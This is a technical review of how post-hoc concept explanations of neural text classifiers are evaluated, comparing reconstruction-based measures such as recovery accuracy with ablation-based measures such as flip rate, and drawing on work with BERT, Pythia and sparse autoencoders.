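# Reconstruction accuracy and causal effect in post-hoc explanations of neural classifiers

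## How a concept explanation of a classifier is built and tested

A neural text classifier takes a text, such as an article or a review, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Before choosing the label, it represents the text as a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which means very little to a human reader. To make the hidden state readable, a concept explanation uses an algorithm that searches the space of hidden states for a few directions, called concepts, that ideally match ideas a person can name, such as basketball or oil prices. It then describes each input by how strongly each concept is present in it.

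Researchers test a concept explanation in two ways. They rebuild the hidden state from the concepts alone and check whether the classifier still makes the same decision. They also remove a single concept and check whether the decision changes.

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned for four classification tasks. They used independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to extract 20 concepts per task. Rebuilding the hidden state from those 20 concepts preserved 99.52% of BERT's decisions, while removing a single concept changed 2.48% of decisions on average. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, the figures were 99.80% and 0.57%. The 20 separate removals on AG News can therefore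 change the labels of at most 11.4% of articles, so for at least 88.6% of articles no single removal changes the label.

### Why a post-hoc explanation needs testing

These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the concepts are extracted from a classifier that has already been trained in the ordinary way and whose weights stay fixed. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, distinguish this from explanation by design, where engineers build the concepts into the network. The best-known example of explanation by design is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts a list of human-chosen concepts and then computes its output from that list, so the output depends on the concepts by construction. A post-hoc explanation lacks this guarantee because the classifier computes its answer from the full hidden state, and the concept scores are a redescription of that state. Whether they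 capture what drives the answer has to be tested empirically.

Demand for post-hoc explanations comes largely from fields where a wrong decision can do serious harm. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) gives the usual motive, that in law or healthcare the reasons for a prediction matter as much as whether it was correct, and the usual warning that a convincing explanation may be inaccurate.

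Different uses lean on different tests. Suppose an auditor has to establish that a recruitment classifier ignores the applicant's gender, and finds no gender concept in the explanation. That is reassuring only if the concepts account for nearly all of the decisions. If they fail to reproduce a fifth of them, whatever drives that fifth is missing from the list, and it might be gender. (Even a complete list is weaker evidence than it looks, since gender could hide inside a concept with an innocent name.)

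The removal test is needed to predict what an edit would do. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a film review that contains the phrase "hot mess" and that a sentiment classifier rates 90% negative. Because "hot" often appears next to "mess", an extractor may offer "weather" as one of the concepts behind the rating. Removing "weather" leaves the rating at 90%, while removing "directing" lowers it to 60%. A reader who trusted the weather concept would wrongly expect its removal to change the rating.

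### From an article to a class

Every method starts by cutting the trained network in two at some layer. The lower part, φ, maps an input x to the hidden state h = φ(x). The upper part, ψ, maps a hidden state to a probability for each class, so the whole classifier computes ψ(φ(x)). Le Bail and colleagues cut late in the network. In BERT, they take the vector just before the classification head, at a special marker token that summarises the whole text. In models that generate text, they cut after the second-to-last transformer block (one of the model's stacked layers) and take the vector at the last token before the answer.

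One of their AG News examples is an Agence France-Presse report that Lithuania had beaten the United States 94–90 in Olympic men's basketball. The dataset labels it Sports. Their fine-tuned copy of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, filed it under World. With concepts from ClassifSAE, the extractor that the same paper introduces, the article takes this path:

1. The lower part of Pythia-1B turns the article into a hidden state h of 2,048 numbers.
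2. An encoder turns h into concept scores z = (z₁, …, zₘ), one for each concept. Three concepts are active on this article. Two of them mostly accompany Sports articles, and the other accompanies World news.
3. A decoder g maps the scores back to a reconstructed hidden state ĥ = g(z). When the decoder is linear, as it is here, it multiplies each concept's direction by its score and adds the results to a fixed starting vector.
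4. The upper part receives ĥ in place of h and outputs ψ(ĥ).

The article counts as recovered if the most probable class under ψ(ĥ) is World, as it was under ψ(h). This holds even though World is the wrong label, because the check compares the result with the classifier's own decision. Recovery accuracy (RAcc) is the share of inputs that are recovered. The decoder and the upper part together form a surrogate, which stands in for the classifier and computes the output from the explanation.

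Ablation repeats the last two steps with one score set to zero. Suppose the World concept has a score of 2.0 and the two Sports concepts have 0.8 and 0.7 (these numbers are invented). To remove the World concept, we feed the decoder (0, 0.8, 0.7) instead of (2.0, 0.8, 0.7) and pass the new state through the upper part. If the surrogate's prediction changes from World to Sports, the ablation has flipped the decision. If the prediction is still World, what remained in the reconstructed state was enough to produce that label. The flip rate of a concept is the share of inputs whose class changes, either over all inputs (the global effect) or only over those where the concept is active (the conditional effect). The 2.48% for BERT is a conditional average, but it equals the global average because independent component analysis leaves every concept active on every input.

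Le Bail and colleagues traced the World concept to the agency's tag, "(AFP) AFP", and concluded that this concept had led Pythia-1B to the wrong label. Their evidence was attribution, which uses gradients to estimate which words raised a concept's score. Attribution can explain why the concept was active, but not whether that activity caused the label. The direct way to check is to ablate the concept on this article.

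The concepts also need names. Researchers commonly list the words or texts with the highest scores, or show those texts to a language model and ask it for a label. The name doesn't affect recovery accuracy or flip rate. If a direction labeled "basketball" actually tracks scorelines of any kind, correcting the label would change neither measure.

### How the extractors find concepts

Most extractors start with a matrix A whose rows are the hidden states of many inputs. They look for a small set of directions V and a table of scores U that minimize the squared error of the approximation A ≈ UVᵀ. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that principal component analysis, k-means, non-negative matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders all solve versions of this problem. These methods differ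 in the constraints they place on U and V.

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the mutually perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary most. No linear reconstruction with the same number of concepts has a smaller squared error. But a feature present in every example adds no variance, so explaining the class "dog" with PCA on pictures of dogs can miss the dog's head.

Independent component analysis (ICA) subtracts the mean and then looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent of one another and do not follow a bell curve. The decoder inverts this transformation as closely as possible. The method does not push any of the scores to zero.

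K-means sorts the hidden states into clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as a concept. Every input gets exactly one concept, the nearest centre, which also serves as the reconstruction of its hidden state. This keeps reconstructions close to hidden states that occur in practice, but it can't describe an article as being about both sport and diplomacy.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the hidden states, the directions or the scores. Concepts can therefore add up but never cancel, so they tend to be recognisable parts of things. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) compared NMF with PCA and clustering on image classifiers and found that NMF best balanced reconstruction and interpretability. PCA reconstructed better but gave less interpretable concepts, and clustering did the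 reverse. The constraint is a problem for language models, whose activations are often negative. For two of their models in *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) inserted a step that removes negative values and then fine-tuned again, so NMF explained a modified classifier in those cases.

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) used the classifier itself to find concepts. Their method learns the directions and the decoder together by gradient descent, so that the upper part of the classifier gives the correct label when it receives the reconstructed state. Further terms in the objective make each concept more similar to its nearest training examples and less similar to the other concepts. A concept's score is the inner product of its direction with the hidden state, set to zero below a threshold, and the decoder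 is a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. In the paper, ConceptSHAP is the measure of each concept's importance, but later authors use the name for the whole extractor.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few active directions from a large learned set. In Le Bail and colleagues' experiments, the set has twice as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, and 10 of them are active on each input. To compare SAEs with methods that yield 20 concepts, they keep only directions that help predict the classifier's label. For an ordinary SAE, they use a simple linear classifier to select these directions after training. ClassifSAE trains such a classifier together with the autoencoder, which concentrates the relevant information in the directions it keeps.

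Zhao and colleagues' HI-Concept extends ConceptSHAP with a term that rewards concepts whose removal changes the output. It is the only one of these extractors that optimises the effect of removal. PCA, ICA, k-means, NMF and the ordinary SAE fit only the hidden state, while ConceptSHAP and ClassifSAE also fit the output. It is therefore not very surprising that most of these methods do better at reconstruction than at ablation, but this does not explain why the effects are as small as half a percent.

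Good reconstruction does not make an explanation useful either. Poché and colleagues used language models in place of human readers. The model read an explanation of a classifier and then guessed the classifier's output on new texts. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the reader, NMF ranked first among the extractors. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition ranked below no explanation at all, even though singular value decomposition scores better on several of the standard metrics. A simulated reader only approximates a person, but this is some reason not to choose an extractor by reconstruction alone.

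### One word for two tests

The field has no settled vocabulary for the two tests, and "faithfulness" is the most confusing term. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), the preprint that introduced HI-Concept, defines faithfulness as the surrogate's ability to mimic the classifier's predictions and measures it by recovery accuracy. It uses "causality" for the effects of removal. Le Bail and colleagues call the first property completeness and use "faithful or causal" for the second. The same results for the 20 ICA concepts on BERT therefore make them almost perfectly faithful by the preprint's definition but barely faithful by Le Bail and colleagues' definition.

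Other work uses "faithfulness" for both reconstruction accuracy and causal effect. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) trains NMF concepts to preserve the classifier's predictions after reconstruction and calls this faithfulness, but also scores faithfulness by how steeply accuracy falls as the most important concepts are deleted. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses "decision faithfulness" for both sufficiency, tested by keeping only the top concepts, and comprehensiveness, tested by removing them. The *Interpreto* library applies "concept-space faithfulness" to the reconstruction error of the hidden state, which does not involve the classifier's output.

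From here on, completeness means how well a whole set of concepts can recover the classifier's decisions, and recovery accuracy is one measure of it. Ablation means setting one concept's score to a fixed or resampled value while leaving the others unchanged, and the flip rate is one measure of its effect. Causal faithfulness means agreement between the effects an explanation attributes to its concepts and the effects those concepts have in the classifier. A high flip rate does not establish causal faithfulness, because an explanation can also overstate a concept's influence on the classifier.

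## What a high reconstruction score shows

Twenty concepts recover 99.52% of BERT's decisions. How strongly this supports them as an explanation of the classifier depends on how easily another set of 20 directions could do the same. If the classifier has few classes and we cut it close to its output, random directions can do about as well, so a high score is weak evidence that the extractor found the right concepts.

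### Four ways to score a reconstruction

Yeh and colleagues define the completeness score of a set of concepts as

completeness = (a* − r) / (a − r)

Here a is the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The term a* is the best accuracy any decoder could achieve by turning the concept scores into a hidden state and passing it to the classifier's upper part. The score is 0 if the concepts allow only random guessing and 1 if they allow the classifier's full accuracy. Nobody can search every possible decoder, so Yeh and colleagues train one network and use its accuracy. The number they report is therefore a lower bound on the score they define.

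Both accuracies count agreement with the true labels, which is a strange way to measure how well an explanation matches a classifier. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 90% of the time and four concepts scored 0.97. With chance at 50%, the surrogate was right on 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8% of reviews. The surrogate and the classifier could disagree on anywhere from 1.2% to 21.2% of reviews without changing the score. The score could even exceed 1 if the concept scores held information about the label that the classifier does not use.

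Recovery accuracy avoids this problem because it compares the surrogate's prediction with the classifier's own, but it is coarse. If the classifier gives World a probability of 95% and the surrogate gives it 51%, the article still counts as recovered.

The logit error is a finer measure. A logit is the raw number a classifier assigns to a class before converting its outputs into probabilities. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, which calls its method ICE, adds up the absolute differences between the surrogate's and the classifier's logits for the true class, then divides by the total size of the classifier's logits for that class. The measure therefore leaves out errors on all other classes.

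Squared error on the hidden state does not measure changes in the output. A large error can be harmless if later layers discard the directions in which it lies, which is the reason Le Bail and colleagues give for preferring recovery accuracy. Later layers may also amplify a small error enough to do damage. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA, which minimises squared error, also maximises a squared-error version of their score, but only if the upper part preserves distances and the classifier fits the labels perfectly, conditions they call extremely stringent.

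| Measure | What it compares | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | Predicted class | True labels |
| Recovery accuracy | Predicted class | Classifier's prediction |
| ICE's logit error | Logit of the true class | Classifier's logit |
| Squared error | Hidden state | Classifier's hidden state |

All four measures apply to a set of concepts as a whole, and a set's score need not divide neatly among its members. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reports whether an odd number of m fair coins came up heads. Anyone who knows all the coins but one can still only guess the output, so m − 1 concepts score 0 and all m score 1. (To share out the credit, they use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a member's contribution over all subsets.)

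### What Yeh and colleagues found

Two of the four IMDB concepts contain negative phrases, with words like "awful" and "waste" or "not" and "doesn't", and the other two lean positive. Yeh and colleagues also appended phrases typical of each concept to the test reviews. The classifier's average positive score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 with phrases from the negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with phrases from the others. This is better evidence of influence than the reconstruction score of 0.97, because it comes from changing the reviews and measuring how the classifier responds. But a phrase like "wasting my time" would probably lower the score whichever concept it came from.

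Their test on images used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animal classes, and a network with 90% accuracy. The method found 70 concepts, or 53 after removing near-duplicates. Several were shared between classes, such as a grass texture that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The concepts scored higher on completeness than those from competing methods, and much higher than those the same method found without the completeness term in its objective. Completeness stayed above 0.9 while the weights on the interpretability terms varied tenfold. So a method can optimise completeness without sacrificing interpretability, at least as those terms measure it.

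Neither test can show whether the concepts are the right ones, because nobody knows what the right ones are. To check this, Yeh and colleagues built artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, with 15 yes-or-no labels that depended on only five of the shapes. They used each method to extract five concepts. People then looked at the image patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the completeness method, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means, and 3.0 with ACE, which clusters image segments.

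This is good evidence that optimising completeness can recover the right concepts, but the task was unusually favourable. The network had to represent all five shapes because the fifteen labels combined them in different ways, whereas a film-review classifier only has to represent how positive the review is.

### Why a few numbers are enough near the output

If the upper part of the classifier is a single linear layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant. The predicted class then depends only on the differences between logits, and with C classes there are C − 1 independent differences. On AG News, which has four classes, three numbers computed from the hidden state therefore determine every prediction, whatever the hidden state's length. Le Bail and colleagues' tasks have between two and four classes, so 20 concepts are far more than the minimum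 for such a classifier.

That explains why a short list of concepts can be enough, but PCA and ICA never see the classifier's outputs. They need some other reason to pick out the dimensions that matter. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found one. They trained 480 image classifiers, covering three architectures and seven datasets, well past the point where the training error reaches zero. In the last layer before the output, a regular pattern emerged, which they named neural collapse:

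- The hidden states of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles. For four classes they form a regular tetrahedron.
- The weights that the final layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The centred means sum to zero, so C of them span only C − 1 dimensions. Once the scatter within classes has gone, all the remaining variance lies in those dimensions. A method that looks for variance will find the differences between classes first, without ever seeing a label. (ICA, in its usual implementation, begins by keeping the directions of largest variance.)

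*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes the pattern as well documented in deep networks, but Papyan and colleagues measured it on training images, with the same number in each class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not carry over to test images for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a common image benchmark. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists few classes and noise-free labels among the usual conditions for collapse. Fine-tuned text classifiers have few classes, but labels for sentiment or offensive language are noisy.

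Le Bail and colleagues' results are consistent with a partial collapse. ICA recovered over 99% of decisions in each of the five language models they fine-tuned. It recovered 96.74% in Mistral and 93.57% in Llama, which they adapted to the task by training only a prompt, leaving the models' weights unchanged. These are also the two largest models, so size could explain the lower recovery instead.

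A four-class example shows that concepts can give perfect reconstruction even when they are meaningless. Suppose the collapse is complete, so that every hidden state equals its class mean, and the hidden state has 768 coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the three informative dimensions come first, we can write the class means as (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each followed by 765 zeros. Now draw 20 directions at random. If one of them begins 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, its scores for the four classes are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8. Each direction supplies one linear equation in the three informative coordinates. Three random directions are almost certain to determine those coordinates exactly, which makes the other 17 redundant. A linear decoder fitted to the data therefore rebuilds every hidden state, and recovery accuracy is 100%, although none of the 20 directions represents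 anything. Real hidden states scatter around their class means, and the extra equations then help to average out the scatter.

### What a trained decoder adds

A linear decoder needs three directions in this example, but a small neural network needs only one because the four scores 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8 are all different. The network can learn to output the first class's typical hidden state when it receives 0.6, the second class's when it receives 0.4, and so on. The decoder then does the classifying, and the concept only has to supply a different number for each class.

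Yeh and colleagues keep the classifier's own upper part in the surrogate, partly so that the score reflects the model under study. This constrains the decoder early in a network, because it has to produce a state that many further layers will process correctly, but hardly constrains it just before the output, where it can pick a class and output a typical state for that class.

A decoder can also combine concepts in ways that the explanation doesn't mention. Suppose a label depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concept scores can determine the label, but a network with 500 hidden units easily learns the rule. The pair then gets the maximum completeness score, even though a person reading the two scores would still have to discover the rule. If the classifier never used the pair, the decoder may be relying on signals that play no part in the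 classifier's decisions.

Concept bottleneck models have a related problem called leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept itself. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes earlier work in which a label predictor used such information in continuous concept scores. He defends some leakage as necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, provided that correcting a concept by hand still improves the prediction. That may be reasonable for someone building a model, but leakage is a problem when explaining an existing classifier, because the reconstruction can succeed by using information that the concept's name doesn't convey.

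### Testing the measures with random concepts

If a measure of reconstruction works, replacing the concepts with random ones should lower the score. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, ran this check on an image classifier for Caltech-101, a dataset with 101 object classes. They compared three explanations, each with one concept per class. The "perfect" explanation used the direction of each class's weight vector in the classifier's final layer as the concept, and the vector's length as the concept's importance. The second kept these concepts but drew the importances at random, and the third drew both at random.

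They scored each explanation with ConceptSHAP's trained decoder, ICE's fixed linear reconstruction and their own surrogate, SURF. The table gives recovery accuracy averaged over ten runs, not Yeh and colleagues' completeness score.

| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP, trained on class probabilities | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
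| ConceptSHAP, trained on logits | 6.13% | 6.13% | 6.1% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The other measurements suggest that the 97.6% is real. The surrogate's class probabilities were close to the classifier's, while its logits were off by 168 on average. So the decoder picked the right class, but with greatly exaggerated confidence. This is the same one-direction trick as in the four-class example, but with a hundred classes.

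The 9% for the perfect explanation is odd, and the concepts can't be the cause, since ICE and SURF recover every decision from the same ones. Kumar and Ahuja attribute it to the limitations of ConceptSHAP's measure, but their own adaptation of the measure probably matters too. In Yeh and colleagues' version, the decoder receives all the concept scores together. In Kumar and Ahuja's, a single decoder serves every class and receives one class's score at a time, without the class's identity. Under the perfect explanation, the scores follow much the same pattern for every class, high if it is the predicted class and low if it isn't. The decoder can produce only one hidden state for a given high score, and if the class weights sum to zero, as they do under neural collapse, no single state can raise every class's logit. Random directions give each class its own characteristic scores, which a flexible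 network can learn to distinguish. The training may also have gone badly, since the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* gives a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is high for the optimiser used.

The row below it gives a further reason for caution, since the same decoder with a different training objective scored about 6% on both perfect and random concepts. The experiment shows that a trained decoder can reach a very high score on meaningless concepts, but not that ConceptSHAP's measure generally prefers them.

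ICE's score stays perfect under random importances because its surrogate never uses them, but the score drops to 3.3% when the concepts are random too. It is therefore still a reasonable test of the concepts, but the importances need a separate test.

### A surrogate without a decoder

Kumar and Ahuja designed SURF to avoid these problems. They argue that a surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. SURF therefore has no decoder and nothing to train. It predicts each class's logit as the sum of the concept scores, each weighted by its importance for that class. It then measures two errors over all classes. The first is the average absolute difference in logits, and the second is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely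 different ones.

A method can agree with the classifier on the top class for most images and still have a high probability error. With random importances, SURF agreed with the classifier on 97.5% of images, but its probability error was 0.862.

SURF passes the randomization check almost by construction, because the perfect explanation is the final layer and SURF uses the same formula as that layer. The check is therefore stronger evidence against the other measures than for SURF.

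Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven extraction methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders did best, agreeing with the classifier on 99.2% of images with a probability error of 0.195. ICE agreed on 98.9% but had an error of 0.628, and ConceptSHAP agreed on only 6.3%. On VGG11, an older image classifier, the sparse autoencoder's agreement fell to 62.4%. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model.

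That conclusion is too strong for some of them. For ConceptSHAP, the benchmark extracted 100 concepts, kept the five most important for each class and dropped the decoder trained with them, so the 6.3% is for a heavily cut-down version. Other methods compute importances to rank concepts, but SURF uses them as coefficients in a sum, so a correct ranking on the wrong scale would reconstruct the output poorly. Still, it is fair to criticize an explanation that displays scores and importances if a reader can't combine them to get the output.

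SURF also has a narrower scope than the measures it is meant to replace, because it applies only to the final layer, where the path from hidden state to logits is linear. Kumar and Ahuja leave to future work the intermediate layers, where a high reconstruction score would be harder to achieve by trivial means.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on a language model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE could learn. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

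Explained variance measures reconstruction on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy of the hidden state and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 0.85, the soft-frozen version 0.79, and the version with fixed random directions about 0.58. On a causal editing test, which swaps directions to change one fact about a city while leaving others alone, the soft-frozen version did as well as the trained one (0.73 against 0.72).

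Soft-frozen directions can still learn a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. The trained SAEs also reconstructed better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues tested for significance, so explained variance does respond to learned directions. But directions that stay close to their random starting points can still reach a score of 0.79, which would look respectable in isolation.

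Their synthetic experiment gives more direct evidence because they knew the true directions. They generated artificial hidden states from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, the type Le Bail and colleagues use as their ordinary SAE, recovered 43%. Rare directions contribute little to the total error, so an SAE can miss most of them and still reconstruct well. This is a problem for auditors, who may be looking for a feature that matters in only a few cases.

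Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the random baselines alongside any new method. The same practice would help with classifiers. If 20 random directions with the same kind of decoder recover 98% of decisions, an extractor that recovers 99.5% should be credited with only the additional 1.5 percentage points.

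### Sufficient information

High recovery accuracy shows that, on inputs like those in the test, the concept scores contain enough information for the chosen decoder to reproduce the classifier's decisions. Whatever drives those decisions must therefore be present in the scores or predictable from them. High accuracy doesn't show which concepts carry that information, or whether the classifier uses them as their names suggest. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that when a system describes a hidden state in English and then rebuilds it from the description, the description can be sufficient to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does.

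## How the effect of removing a concept is measured

Ablation is meant to test whether the classifier uses each concept, which high recovery accuracy does not show. The result depends on how the experimenter measures the change in the output, which inputs they average over, what value they substitute for the concept's score, and which hidden state they edit. These choices differ between papers, so their flip rates may not be comparable.

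### Four measures on four reviews

The surrogate computes class probabilities p from the full list of concept scores, and q after one concept is ablated. Le Bail and colleagues define three measures of the difference between p and q (total variation distance, flip rate and accuracy change). A fourth measure, average impact, comes from the preprint in which Zhao and colleagues introduced HI-Concept.

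- Total variation distance = ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|, summed over the classes c and averaged over inputs. This is the same formula as SURF's probability error.
- Average impact = Σ |p_c − q_c|, summed over classes and averaged over inputs, then over concepts.
- Flip rate = the share of inputs whose most probable class under q differs from the one under p.
- Accuracy change = |accuracy of p − accuracy of q|.

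Zhao and colleagues' formula leaves open how to combine the classes. Summing over them, as above, makes a concept's impact exactly twice its total variation distance. (The printed formula also adds up the test inputs instead of averaging, but the published values, none above 0.15, only make sense as averages.)

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads four film reviews, and an experimenter ablates a concept that favours the positive class. These numbers are invented:

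| Review | True label | Probability of "positive" before | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.99 | 0.60 | stays positive |
| B | positive | 0.55 | 0.45 | flips to negative |
| C | negative | 0.60 | 0.40 | flips to negative |
| D | negative | 0.10 | 0.10 | stays negative |

With two classes, the total variation distance for a review is the change in the probability of "positive". The four changes are 0.39, 0.10, 0.20 and 0, which average 0.17. The average impact is twice that, about 0.35. Two of the four decisions flip, so the flip rate is 50%.

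Review A's probability changes the most, but the review doesn't count towards the flip rate because "positive" is still the more probable class at 0.60. Review B counts as a flip, although its probability moves by only 0.10. With more classes, the probability can fall even further without a flip: on a four-class task like AG News, the leading class can drop from 0.99 to 0.26 and remain the prediction if the other three share the rest equally. A confident classifier can therefore have a low flip rate even when removing the concept greatly reduces its confidence.

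The accuracy change depends on whether accuracy is measured against the true labels or the classifier's own decisions. The surrogate matches the true labels on three of the four reviews both before and after the ablation, because B becomes wrong and C becomes right. The accuracy change is therefore zero, even though half of the decisions flipped. Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy against the classifier's decisions. If the surrogate matched all four of those at the start, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The accuracy change measured this way cannot exceed the flip rate, and it equals the flip rate whenever the surrogate starts with perfect recovery accuracy.

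Le Bail and colleagues found that their three measures were highly correlated and ranked the extractors in the same order, so their main comparison gives only the flip rate. The measures don't always agree so well. For ConceptSHAP on IMDB with T5, a Google language model, Zhao and colleagues report an average impact of 0.000 and an accuracy change of 20.21 percentage points. Many of the surrogate's predictions were probably almost tied, so tiny changes in probability were enough to flip them.

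### Averaging over all inputs or only some

In causal inference, the average treatment effect is the expected change in an outcome if everyone in a population receives a treatment rather than no one. The average treatment effect on the treated is the same comparison restricted to the people who received the treatment. Le Bail and colleagues base the global effect on the first average and the conditional effect on the second, with the inputs where the concept is active as the treated group.

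If a concept is active on 380 of the 7,600 test articles in AG News (5%), and ablating it flips the decision on 152 of those, its conditional effect is 152/380 = 40% and its global effect is 152/7,600 = 2%. A concept that is active on every article has the same global effect if ablating it flips the decision on 2% of them. The global effect measures how much of the classifier's overall behaviour depends on the concept, but someone who wants to know why a particular article got its label needs the conditional effect.

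When ablation means setting the score to zero, and inactive concepts already have a score of zero, the two are linked by a simple formula:

global effect = share of inputs where the concept is active × conditional effect

The choice of average therefore matters when comparing extractors. In Le Bail and colleagues' results for BERT, ClassifSAE has a conditional flip rate of 9.86%, compared with 2.48% for ICA. But ClassifSAE's concepts are active on only 9.53% of inputs on average, while ICA's are active on all of them. Multiplying the averages gives ClassifSAE a global flip rate of roughly 0.9%, which would put it below ICA's 2.48%. The exact figure depends on whether the more active concepts are also the more influential ones. Le Bail and colleagues report conditional effects to avoid penalizing sparse concepts, which is reasonable, but that choice probably determines which of these two methods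 ranks higher.

The comparison with treatment effects is loose. If the treatment is having the concept, an average treatment effect would include the effect of adding the concept to inputs that lack it. Removal can't measure this, because those inputs already have a concept score of zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. The global effect is therefore just the conditional effect averaged with zeros from those inputs.

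Conditional effects are also computed from fewer inputs. Two flips among five active articles give 40% as well, but five articles are too few to conclude much from. The cut-off for "active" matters too, because sparse autoencoders often give small non-zero scores to inputs where a concept is not really present. To measure interpretability, Le Bail and colleagues split each concept's scores into a high and a low group instead of cutting at zero. Counting only strong activations would usually raise a conditional effect, since there is less to remove when an activation is weak.

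### What to put in the concept's place

An ablation must replace the old score with another value, and that value can have effects of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of a replacement. It can delete information that the model was using, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the model by supplying false information, either making one input look like another or producing a combination that never occurred in training.

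In their example, a model has only two possible inputs, each with its own label, and tells them apart using a single component. If a replacement only deletes the component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 50%. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label. Both replacements remove the original information, but the second also adds false information, which raises the loss from log 2 (about 0.69) to infinity.

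The usual replacements for a component's value are zero, its mean, and its value on another input drawn at random (a resampled value). Their effects depend on how the extractor sets up its scores. The table compares a sparse concept, which is active on 5% of articles and scores 2.0 on each of them, with a centred concept, whose scores average zero.

| Replacement | Sparse concept | Centred concept |
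|---|---|---|
| Zero | The concept is absent, as in 95% of articles | The concept is at its average level |
| Mean | 0.1, a score that no article has | Same as zero |
| Resampled | 0 in 95% of draws, 2.0 in the rest | Another article's score, above or below average |
| Optimized | The constant that best preserves the predictions | The constant that best preserves the predictions |

Zero therefore means "absent" for a sparse autoencoder and "average" for ICA, which subtracts the mean first. Ablating an ICA score of −1.5 raises it to zero. The sparse autoencoder's flip rate measures how often the surrogate's decision changes when the concept is removed, while ICA's measures how often it changes when the article is made average in that respect. An average score may also be unrealistic. The random direction in the earlier four-class example gave scores of 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8, which average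 zero, although no article scores near zero. Zeroing makes little sense for k-means, because each input has only one concept and removing it leaves a hidden state of all zeros.

Resampling can add a concept as well as remove it. For the sparse concept in the table, it removes the concept from active articles 95% of the time, so a conditional flip rate of 40% becomes 38%. It also adds the concept to 5% of the articles that lack it. If this flips 40% of those, the global flip rate is 3.8%, compared with 2% for zeroing. The extra flips are real effects of the concept, but they come from adding it.

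Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. They call this optimal ablation, and prove that any other replacement that carries no information about the input gives an average loss at least as large. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants give, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. In practice, the search starts from the mean and improves on it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 gradient descent steps.

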